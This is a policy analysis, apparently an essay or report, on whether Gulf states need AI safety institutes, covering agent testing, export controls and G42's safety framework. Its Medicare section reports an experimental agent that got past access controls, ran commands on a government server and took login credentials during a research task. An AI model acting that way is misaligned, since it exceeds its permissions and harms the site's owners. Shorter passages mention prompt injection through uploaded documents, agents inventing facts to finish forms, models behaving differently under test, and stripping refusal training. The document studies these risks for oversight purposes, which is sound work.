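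The UAE has some protection against this. Under its August guide for designing agent services, agencies should get the customer's approval before the agent acts, hand unusual cases to a specialist, and let people object or make corrections, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). The woman might notice the wrong number on the summary, but she might miss it if she chose to speak because she finds official forms difficult.

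A tester could find the fault by writing claims with known correct answers and comparing the agent's errors in the two kinds of Arabic. Suppose that it gets 4% of claims wrong in formal Arabic and 8% in Gulf Arabic. With separate claims in each version, the tester would need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

claims per version. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Putting the same claims into both versions would usually reduce the number. This is an affordable test, and a worthwhile one: over 99,000 claims, four extra percentage points would mean almost 4,000 more wrong recommendations. It requires Gulf Arabic speakers and people who know the benefit rules. It does not require anyone who can build a cyber range.

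Other faults need different testers. The agent might apply last year's income limit or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded medical certificate. The official might approve nearly every recommendation. An auditor could check for this by inserting deliberately wrong ones and counting how many the official approves.

A subtler fault could come from how the government measures success. Mohammed Rashid bin Talia, an official who presented the UAE guide, said the measure would be whether an assistant completes the service. If developers train an agent towards that goal, it may learn to fill a gap in a benefits form with a plausible guess. AISI has already found the same problem in its cyber evaluations, where models took shortcuts.

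The table gives a rough judgement of which body would catch each fault, assuming competent staff and the remit each body normally has.

| Fault | Security testing lab | Ministry or sector regulator | Hired firm | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a Gulf Arabic word | Unlikely | Likely, with dialect speakers | Likely, if the contract covers dialect | Only if it writes Gulf Arabic tests |
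| Applies an old income limit | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, with the ministry's help | Unlikely |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a document | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Official approves bad recommendations | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Invents a fact to finish the form | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Same flaw appears in several ministries | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

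### Would an institute test better?

The people who run the benefit are better placed than an institute to find the two faults that would probably shortchange the most claimants, the dialect error and the outdated rule, because they know the rules and see the complaints. A regulator can also do more about the faults it finds. In May the UAE cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that would cover licensing, safety standards and legal liability. A health regulator with those powers could keep a faulty agent out of hospitals, whereas an institute would normally have to persuade someone else to do so. Financial regulators can likewise act against a bank that uses a faulty agent.

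Ministries have a weakness as testers, though, because they want their agents to launch. Since October, the UAE has had an Agentic AI Application Lab where ministries develop, test and approve new services. It checks whether a service is ready and what customers think of it, so it would be a sensible place to run the Gulf Arabic test. But the same ministries help build and approve the services, and the prime minister is judging their ministers on speed. A minister who delays an agent for three months to fix its dialect errors may look worse than one who launches it with the errors. This is a good reason to want a tester outside the ministries.

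Hired firms could test government AI systems, but many of the obvious candidates also sell AI products or services. The UAE has chosen nine technology companies to train federal staff in agentic AI, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Accenture, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). A ministry could find a specialist without such interests, but the ministry would still choose what the firm tested and could withhold an embarrassing report. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA has accredited more than 60 companies in AI governance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير أممي يبرز تبنّي السعودية منظومة مؤسسية قوية للحكومة الرقمية*, but the accreditation seems to recognise companies that follow SDAIA's principles and does not make them qualified testers.

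An institute would be most useful for the last two rows of the table. FedAI gives federal bodies a common platform, with a single gateway to AI, and lets them share solutions. That saves money, but a flaw in one popular model could then affect the tax office and the passport office on the same day. A health regulator would see only the part that affected patients. Few ministries would do good research on why agents invent facts, or on whether agents behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them.

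Even this does not show that the UAE needs a new body. The Cyber Security Council's testing lab is outside the service ministries and already examines agents. It could hire Gulf Arabic speakers, borrow benefits experts from the ministries, and look for flaws that recur across government. If it also hired researchers to study the underlying models and published their findings, it would effectively be an AI safety institute. The argument from public services therefore mainly supports expanding the lab, and supports going further only insofar as the UAE needs to understand those models.

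The cabinet could make any of these options more effective through its purchasing rules. In November it approved a new section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies. If that section required an independent test report before a ministry could buy an agent, the tester would not have to persuade ministries to take part.

Saudi Arabia has no known lab to expand. SDAIA runs a supervised sandbox for trying out new products, but its tracks cover only personal data and making money from data, and just six products and services graduated from it in 2025. SDAIA is also running the trial of the national agent, so it should not be the only body to judge whether the agent is ready. The case for a new public tester is therefore stronger in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. The tester's first job would be deployment testing, which would have to begin before anyone could build a full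 institute because the launch is due in February.

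## The argument from international standing and American trust

The fullest public case for a UAE institute is mostly about the country's international standing. MBRSG, the Dubai school of government that proposed one in July 2025, presented it as a complement to the UAE's new role as the Middle East's centre for AI infrastructure. There is no known comparable Saudi proposal, though much of the reasoning would also apply to Saudi Arabia.

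### The 2025 proposal

MBRSG starts from the agreements the UAE and the United States made in 2025. By its account, these cover $150 billion of AI infrastructure and give the UAE access to advanced American chips. In return, the UAE made binding commitments to prevent anyone from diverting the technology. The planned data centres in Abu Dhabi could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles. MBRSG argues that a country with so much computing power has to help protect AI systems abroad as well as its own.

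Its institute would research advanced AI security, work on "verification mechanisms" and coordinate with other countries. Verification presumably means ways for one party to check that another is keeping its promises, for example about where its chips are or what it is training on them.

The most relevant advantage that MBRSG says the UAE would bring is its strength in cybersecurity. AISI's best-known tests are simulated cyberattacks, and people who detect real attacks know what a realistic one looks like, though they would still have to learn how to test models. MBRSG also points to large state investments through MGX and G42. An institute would be cheap by comparison, since even $100 million a year is less than 0.1% of $150 billion.

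The other advantage is harder to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. MBRSG calls the UAE a trusted partner to competing AI powers, presumably the United States and China. A neutral host could be valuable if the two ever wanted to test models together. But Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that his country was "all-in on American tech" and was not hedging, according to The National. Beijing would not see an institute that depended on American goodwill as neutral, and Washington would be alarmed if an institute holding unreleased American models also worked closely with Chinese developers.

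Supporters could argue that an institute would secure access to American chips, bring a seat in the International Network of government testers, and let the Gulf shape testing standards.

### Would an institute secure American chips?

MBRSG says that an institute would fit the security obligations in the UAE's partnership with the United States. In July 2026, the US Commerce Department raised the UAE's export status even though the country had no institute, which weakens the stronger argument that the UAE needs one to keep importing chips.

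The United States sorts countries into groups that help determine which sensitive goods they can receive without an individual licence. It removed the UAE from two restricted groups, one for chemical and biological items and one for missile technology, and added it to a favoured group called A:5. The UAE was the first Arab country to get this status, according to Gulf News' *Major US boost for UAE*.

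Advanced AI chips remain under tighter control. The UAE still needs a licence for them unless every recipient is on an approved list. The list includes the UAE government, eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then, and they would then have to apply to stay on the list.

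The department gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in America. It also praised the UAE's controls on sensitive trade, which an American export control officer in the country helps monitor, but none of its reasons concerned how AI models behave.

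The department also credited the UAE's commitment to preventing "the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology" in its press release, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. "Misuse" could include training a dangerous model, but the assurances that officials and companies have described cover hardware and access to it. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said an agreement between the two governments had led to the design of a "regulated technology environment". According to The National, he described physical protection against diversion and security controls on access to the systems.

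G42 is also building a system to show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the AI supply chain, will copy its system. In November the UAE signed an international declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

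These safeguards serve a different purpose from model testing. A data centre could keep every chip in the right building and admit only approved users, yet still train a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen. An institute that only tested models might discover that capability, but it would not notice chips being smuggled out. MBRSG's "verification mechanisms" might detect smuggling, depending on what it means by the term. Taking on that work would bring the institute closer to what Washington has asked for, and further from what AISI does.

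The July decision shows that the UAE does not have to found an institute before the United States will trust it with chips, but an institute could still make a difference. The department will assess other companies case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy interests as well as the companies' compliance records. Those interests are broad enough to include what a model trained in the Gulf can do, and a future administration might ask for evidence about it. An institute with several years of credible results could then provide that evidence. However, it could not produce those results by April, and the US government has given no public sign that it wants them.

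An institute may benefit more from existing American trust than it would add to it. UAE government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and Covington notes that government users can also receive certain cybersecurity items more easily. A new institute could therefore equip itself more easily than in 2025, if it were a government agency. The approval excludes state-owned companies and organisations that work under government contracts or grants, so a testing team at a state-funded university might need separate permission.

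Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status, and Combs lists Qatar but not Saudi Arabia among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Yet Saudi Arabia has also obtained American chips without an institute. Nvidia agreed in May 2025 to supply 18,000 advanced chips to Humain. If Riyadh wants the UAE's status, the Emirati precedent suggests that it should work on export controls, chip tracking and defence ties first, and testing models would be a very indirect route to that status.

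### A seat in the International Network

The International Network brings together government bodies that test advanced AI. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. After a meeting in San Diego, it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

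In July 2026, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

Kenya is the most encouraging precedent for the Gulf because it does not build frontier models. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that when Kenya and Australia joined the network, neither had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. So a country could join without a frontier developer or an institute, at least at the beginning.

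It is less clear that a country could join now. The ten members in July 2026 were the same ten that had been due to meet in San Francisco, so there was no example of a country joining later. Neither AISI's July account nor the UK government's announcement of the new name explains how a country would apply.

The choice of the first members suggests that diplomacy mattered. Germany and Italy had signed the Network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, and looked like potential members. But in September 2024, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place. The EU's seat may have made separate seats for Germany and Italy seem unnecessary, though France has its own.

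CSIS suggested requiring future applicants to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity, because it feared that inexperienced members would make cooperation more burdensome without adding much. CSIS is outside the Network, which may never have adopted this advice, but institutes with few staff to spare would have good reason to agree with it. CSIS also reported in 2024 that the Network worked by consensus or let members opt in to joint work. If the Network still decides by consensus, one reluctant member could keep the UAE or Saudi Arabia out.

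The American position could be decisive but is hard to predict. NIST, the US standards institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". The phrase is presumably aimed at China, but it would be awkward for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, monarchies whose rulers hold most political power. But the US administration has just placed the UAE among its most trusted export partners, and might be happy to sponsor it.

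Even if the Network does require technical capacity, a Gulf state might not need to found a new body to join. CSIS found that members' institutes were housed in very different organisations, including a standards agency in the United States, a government-funded research institute in South Korea and a university centre in Singapore. The UAE could put forward a team from its testing lab or from MBZUAI. The EU's membership is also a precedent for a shared Gulf seat.

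The Network's published work is mostly about methods. In February 2026 it released a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. In July it completed its first best-practice guide, written for third-party evaluators. The guide covers how to define a test's purpose, choose a suitable benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep useful logs.

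Anyone can read that guide, but a member can also debate the next one, hear about other institutes' problems before they publish, and perhaps join tests that would train its staff. It should not expect access to unreleased models, because AISI and CAISI get that through their own agreements with developers, and CSIS warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Membership would therefore help an institute that already runs tests much more than one that has not started.

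### Influence over testing standards

The UAE government already says in *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it contributes to international standards for safe AI. It has practical reasons to want influence over them. Common tests could spare Emirati companies that sell AI abroad from proving the same thing differently in each market. Gulf governments would also benefit if standard tests covered Arabic.

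The Network's first agreed practices show how a member gains influence. CAISI hosted the discussions in San Diego and had been drafting its own guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST said that the resulting consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including that draft. NIST has an interest in making its own centre sound important, but the claim is plausible because a group that has to agree on a text will often start from an existing draft. A Gulf institute without its own method would mostly end up adopting CAISI's.

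Singapore is a better model for the Gulf than the United States. It is a small country, but its institute wrote the piece on testing whole AI systems that AISI presented alongside the July guide. The piece covers how to build realistic test environments, choose representative data, and judge both a system's result and how the system reached it. This is close to deployment testing, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia may soon have more experience with that than most members because of their plans for AI agents in government.

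A Gulf team could, for instance, publish the benefit-claim test in Gulf Arabic, with its sample claims, scoring rules and results. Testers elsewhere could adapt it for Moroccan Arabic or Swiss German. A university or the UAE testing lab could do this without a new institute. An official seat would mainly help the method reach other governments sooner.

The influence would still be limited. The UAE or Saudi Arabia would be one of eleven members of the Network, which writes guidance that testers are free to ignore. NIST has also said that CAISI will advocate for American interests there.

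### Telling tests from announcements

All of this assumes the institute would actually test models. A government that founds one for prestige may get announcements instead of tests. A launch brings attention immediately, whereas a careful evaluation can take months and may embarrass a company whose investment the government wants. If ministers mostly reward good publicity, the institute's staff will learn to spend their time on summits and partnerships.

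The UAE takes an active part in international AI safety efforts. Within about two weeks in November 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, sent a minister to the AI safety summit in Barbados and joined a French-led declaration on protecting children from AI. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that the Paris Peace Forum heard that children must never be exposed to untested AI models. A government that accepts this principle needs someone to test the models.

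MBRSG also runs an initiative called GRASP, which its *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness* describes as a worldwide effort to "map, assess, and deploy AI safety solutions". That could be useful, but assessing safety measures is different from testing what a particular model can do, and a country could sign declarations and support projects like this for years without doing any such testing.

Still, a body founded partly for prestige can do serious work. AISI began at a summit that the British government organised to show leadership on AI. Seeking prestige can even help if the institute wants the respect of other testers, because they will judge it by work they can check. Motives are hard to observe from outside, so the institute's output over its first two years would be much better evidence of whether it is serious.

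| Evidence | If the institute mostly makes announcements | If it tests models |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Lists of standards and areas of work | Test designs, settings and scoring rules, with dangerous details removed |
| Results | Every product passes, or no results appear | Named models do badly on some tests, including models from state-backed companies |
| Outside checks | Praise from partners | Another institute repeats a test and gets a similar result |
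| Staff | Mostly policy and events staff, with suppliers running the tests | Its own researchers design tests and can overrule suppliers |
| Effect | More agreements and summits | A developer fixes a model, or a ministry delays a launch |

The need for secrecy would not justify a Gulf institute publishing nothing. In another piece that AISI presented in July, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about chemical weapons. A Gulf institute could do the same, though the UAE testing lab does not yet appear to.

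In its piece on testing with limited time, money and staff, the French institute recommended first identifying the decision a test should inform and the results that would change it. The next step is to run quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Before Saudi Arabia launches its national agent, SDAIA could apply this advice by announcing what error rate would delay the launch, and it could publish the test result even if the agent failed.

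## The objection that Gulf models pose little risk

The best-known evaluations test for abilities that could help someone break into a company or make a weapon. Such abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models, and neither Falcon nor ALLaM is among them. A sceptic in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could conclude that an institute like AISI would spend years and many millions of dollars on testing when there was almost nothing to find.

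Sceptics are probably right that today's Gulf models pose little risk. But that makes an institute unnecessary only if those models stay weak and the institute would test nothing else.

### How far behind the Gulf's models are

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops Falcon, no longer focuses on building the largest models. Faisal Al Bannai, whose council oversees TII, said in October that the institute had first competed at the frontier and then shifted its attention to smaller, more specialised systems. Khaleej Times reported his view that 70–80% of what businesses need does not require "an extremely large model that can boil the ocean".

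The Falcon-H1 models range from 500 million to 34 billion parameters. A later series, Falcon-H1-Tiny, goes down to 90 million, for uses where computing power and energy are limited. In 2023, TII's largest Falcon had 180 billion. Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, because a well-trained small model can beat a much larger old one. But the size of the Falcon-H1 models suggests that TII is not trying to match the best American models, since a developer with that aim would be unlikely to stop at 34 billion.

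In November 2026, however, SDAIA said that Saudi Arabia had developed eight large language models by 2025, five of them "world-leading", and ranked third in the world for developing leading models. The Saudi models include ALLaM and specialised models from other organisations. Arab News reported these claims without test scores or criteria, so it is unclear in what sense the five models are world-leading.

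The small ALLaM nearly tied with GPT-4 on the Saudi-Alignment Benchmark, but that result does not show how far Gulf models are behind the leading American models in dangerous capabilities. The benchmark did not cover those capabilities, and GPT-4 came out about three years before Claude Mythos Preview. To measure the gap in months, a tester would have to run Falcon and ALLaM on the same cyber and biology tests as the leading American models.

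SDAIA's claim also makes it harder for Saudi officials to argue that Gulf models pose little risk. If five Saudi models are world-leading in general ability, someone should test them for dangerous capabilities. The objection still holds if they lead only in Arabic, but that would be a much less impressive achievement.

SDAIA was more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. It said that experts disagree about what AGI is and whether it will arrive, and that recent predictions do not prove it is close. The kingdom therefore treats AGI as one of several possible futures to prepare for early, without fixing a date for it. The preparations SDAIA lists include assessing how advanced AI could affect security. This position is sensible, but hard to reconcile with waiting until Saudi models are dangerous before learning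 how to test them.

It would be cheap to check whether the sceptic is right about current models. Falcon's weights are public, so an outside tester needs nobody's permission. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network by DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19 in tokens, so ten attempts would cost about $12. A 34-billion-parameter Falcon would probably not cost much more. AISI already has the network and could run the test itself, so the weakness of today's models is a good reason not to build a large laboratory just for them.

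### Could the gap close?

AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models gives the most encouraging figures for anyone hoping to catch up. AISI tested two leading models on its cyber ranges and on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On the cyber range that simulates a company network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar gap of 4 to 8 months, based on outside data.

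These numbers do not apply to Falcon. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model in the world at hacking, so their results show only how far behind the leading open-weight models are. Falcon is open-weight too, but a typical open-weight model could be years behind. The study also covered only cyber skills, and a model could be six months behind in those and much further behind in biology.

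The gap may also have widened since then. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

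If a Gulf developer did keep a steady distance from the frontier, its models would still become dangerous eventually:

date a Gulf model gains an ability = date the frontier gained it + the lag

Mythos Preview first completed the simulated attack in April 2026. If Gulf models lagged by two years, a figure used only for illustration, one would do so in April 2028. By then, criminals would probably have had an equally strong Chinese open-weight model for some time. A Falcon model that reached this level after others had would add little to what criminals could already do, and an institute that discovered the ability would be too late to keep it from them.

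However, a Gulf developer could skip most of the lag by downloading a strong foreign model, training it further on Arabic and releasing the result. The new model would keep most of the original's abilities but perhaps not its safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and further training might weaken those refusals by accident. An institute could give both models the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. This test would be useful even if the Gulf's own research is far behind the frontier.

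Saudi Arabia's best-known plan to catch up is a partnership between Humain and the French developer Mistral. A Saudi state fund already holds shares in Mistral, according to ABC Color's *La francesa Mistral firma un contrato millonario para desarrollar la IA* (2026). Mistral announced on 24 August 2026 that the two companies would develop advanced models, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and also planned "frontier models" that perform well in Arabic. It valued the collaboration at hundreds of millions of euros. The announcement included no timetable, and no joint model appears to have been released by early December.

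The model's focus on cybersecurity matters more than its "frontier" label. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in its owner's network will usually be good at finding them in others', so this one would warrant a dangerous-capability test even if it were mediocre at everything else. A French or EU body might test it first, since Mistral is a French company and the EU's AI Office can evaluate models. But a version sold only in Saudi Arabia might fall outside EU law, and then Riyadh would be the natural place to test it.

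### What G42 promised

G42, a Gulf developer, has already accepted that its models could become dangerous. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, as it had agreed to do at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The company took advice on the framework from METR and SaferAI, two non-profits that work on AI risk.

G42's framework uses "frontier capability thresholds", points at which a model becomes capable enough to need stronger protection. According to G42, the first two concern help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. G42 evaluates a model throughout its life. If the model approaches a threshold, the company says it will add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its release.

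G42's safeguards have two four-level scales, one for misuse by customers and one for theft of the model. On the misuse scale, the first level calls for basic protections, the second for live monitoring and filtering of requests, the third for attacks by G42's own testers and a gradual release, and the fourth for "maximum safety protocols". At the first level of the theft scale, G42 sees no significant security risk and could publish the weights. By the third level, it encrypts them and requires several people to approve access.

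G42's accounts of its thresholds differ on autonomy. Its press release, which Zawya carried, included autonomous decision-making among the risks they cover, but its summary lists autonomous operation as a "potential future addition". Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that G42 had looked at autonomy in its internal risk analysis. The company probably studied the risk without settling on a threshold for it. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it would be a serious gap now that the UAE wants AI agents to work in half of its government's sectors.

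G42 also promised an external review every year and a public transparency report. The first review should have taken place by about February 2026, but none had become public by early December. G42 may have had a review and kept it private, since it did not promise to publish them. The four named members of the framework's governance board, including G42's general counsel and chief responsible AI officer, all work for the company. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether G42 has followed its own rules.

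Weak oversight is common among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. G42 scored 25% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, well below Anthropic's 75% but above the median of zero. G42 has also published a framework, which some other developers had not done by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the twelve companies that had published one by that December, and TII, Humain and Mistral were not among them.

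G42 had reputational reasons to write its framework and could have expected to stay below every threshold, so the framework does not prove that its models are dangerous. But G42 also launched the "X-Risks Leaderboard", a public platform for measuring what models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, so a company in Abu Dhabi already sees some value in such tests. An institute could rerun them on G42's models and ask to see the annual reviews. This would be modest but useful work even if every result were reassuring.

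### The Medicare case

Gulf governments use foreign models as well as those built in the Gulf. Al Bannai said that the UAE is "adopting the best-in-class closed models" alongside its own open ones. If a ministry runs its agents on an American model, Falcon's limited capabilities do not reduce the risk from those agents. The most relevant recent incident took place in Australia and involved a model that the Australian government had never bought.

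In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model the ordinary research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After failing to get past access controls at a national health statistics agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on its server. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files and login credentials, and wrote files to the server.

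The harm was small. The site held aggregate statistics, separate from people's medical claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's records. The response was worse than the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of this timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Australia's parliament later received.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
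|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the site offline |
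| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

The email arrived 84 days after the breach, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* calculated, and roughly four weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI later contradicted this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised for both the breach and its response.

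The case is good evidence that a foreign model can harm a government that has weak models or none. It is weaker evidence for testing the models that a government imports, because Australia had not imported this one. The agent was working for OpenAI and found the site over the internet. A Saudi or Emirati website could have the same problem, whatever models the ministry that runs it had approved.

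### What Australia's institute could have done

Australia's AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 and belongs to the International Network, but it did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. On 19 September, a representative of the minister responsible for Services Australia asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on confirming and containing the breach. The representative suggested briefing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager soon contacted the security chief, and the institute later joined the taskforce that reviewed the government's response.

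The institute probably could not have prevented the breach. Evaluators normally examine models that companies plan to release, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one. Membership of the Network did not help either, because the Network has no known system for warning one country about another country's AI companies.

Ordinary testing could also have missed the behaviour. OpenAI found the breach during a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks into a website once in a million research tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a tester would need about

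n = 3 / p = 3 / 0.000001 = 3 million

runs, where p is the chance of a break-in on each run. A hundred clean runs would rule out only rates above about 3%.

A better test would recreate the conditions that led to the break-in. The institute could copy a government website, plant a flaw in it, put the answer to a harmless question behind a login and send an agent to find it. The agent should report that it could not get the answer. If the agent breaks in once in 20 runs on average, about 60 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it. Australia's institute could have built such a test, but it was only months old in June and had no reason to expect this failure. A Gulf institute starting now could work from the Australian example.

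Fixing the website would have been the cheapest protection. After OpenAI reported the flaw, the agency's security testers helped confirm it within days. The UAE's Cyber Security Council presumably has people who could look for similar flaws in Emirati sites without access to OpenAI's models.

An institute would have been more useful after the breach. Staff who knew how to read an agent's records could have questioned OpenAI's first account and perhaps discovered the missing credentials sooner. They could also have repeated the task with OpenAI's public models to see whether customers faced the same danger. Services Australia would have had to call them on the first day, so any Gulf institute should have a written rule requiring ministries to report AI incidents to it immediately.

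### Would foreign developers let a Gulf institute in?

The reply that foreign models carry the risk assumes that a Gulf institute could examine them. It could examine open-weight models freely, but what it could learn about closed models would depend on how much access their developers gave it.

| Access | What a Gulf institute could test | What it would miss | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
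| Public interface | Released products, including their Arabic and their behaviour in government systems | Abilities that safeguards hide, and unreleased models | Nobody beyond the usual terms of service |
| Pre-deployment access | A model before release, perhaps with fewer safeguards | Internal models that the company never plans to release | The developer, and in practice perhaps Washington |
| Work inside the developer | Potentially internal models, records of their behaviour and the company's own safety tests | Whatever the company keeps from its guests | The developer, and probably Washington |

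Testing through the public interface is enough for much of what Gulf ministries need. A team with an ordinary paid account could check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Gulf Arabic, or run the website test on products that anyone can buy. But the developer could object to attacks on its product and close the account, so the institute should get written permission first.

Pre-deployment access is harder to get. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI works with developers to find and fix flaws before their systems come into wide use. AISI had expert staff and published results to offer in return for access. A new Gulf institute would have little of either, so it would have to rely more on its government's bargaining power.

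The Gulf states have some bargaining power with foreign AI developers because they buy American AI, host American companies in their data centres, and own shares in some of the developers. Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI on government services give the emirate a chance to ask for testing rights while OpenAI wants its business.

Australia's partnership with OpenAI did not get it a prompt warning of the breach, which suggests that a partnership alone secures very little. In December 2025, OpenAI made Australia its first Asia Pacific partner in a programme to help governments build AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). Nine months later, Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the government did not formally hear about the breach until a week after that, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.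 Altman may not have known about it when they met, though OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. Gulf governments can probably offer OpenAI more money than Australia did, but they would need to secure specific rights in return.

Hosting data centres gives a government less power than it might seem to. A building's owner cannot see what a tenant's computers are doing unless the contract allows it, and the UAE's agreements with Washington already restrict who can use the American chips. The UAE and the US also depend on each other. G42 needs the US government to renew its approval for those chips in April 2027, so it would be risky for Abu Dhabi to threaten an American company around then.

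American security concerns are likely to be the biggest obstacle to the deeper kinds of access. Testers can work through a private connection without holding a model's weights, which reduces the risk of theft. But a model with its cyber safeguards removed could also be used for cyberattacks, so the US government would have to trust the foreign government using it. The UAE's new export status suggests that Washington trusts it more than it trusts Saudi Arabia, though that status doesn't cover unreleased models. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington would probably consult it before granting access.

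In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company would let outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This kind of access has the best chance of revealing an internal model like the one that broke into the Medicare site. But the pledges don't commit the companies to admitting every government, and the companies would have good reason to start with people they already know. A Gulf institute without a record of published work is unlikely to be among the first admitted, though it would still benefit if the evaluators published what they found.

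Australia has chosen legislation instead. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and said it would create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). According to Head Topics, the regulator will be able to evaluate models itself and seek significant penalties. A Gulf state could copy this, but a developer that disliked the terms might keep its newest model out of a small market. Australia does not yet know how OpenAI and its rivals will respond.

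Purchasing contracts are a more practical route for the Gulf. A ministry needs to see a model before its own agents start using it, not before its public release, and it can arrange that as an ordinary customer. A contract could require the developer to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model behind a government service, so that an institute or testing lab could compare the old and new versions. It could also require the developer to report any unauthorised access to the country's systems, including access by internal models, within 72 hours of discovering it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach no later than 15 August, almost four weeks before it sent the email.

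## The objection that specialists are too scarce

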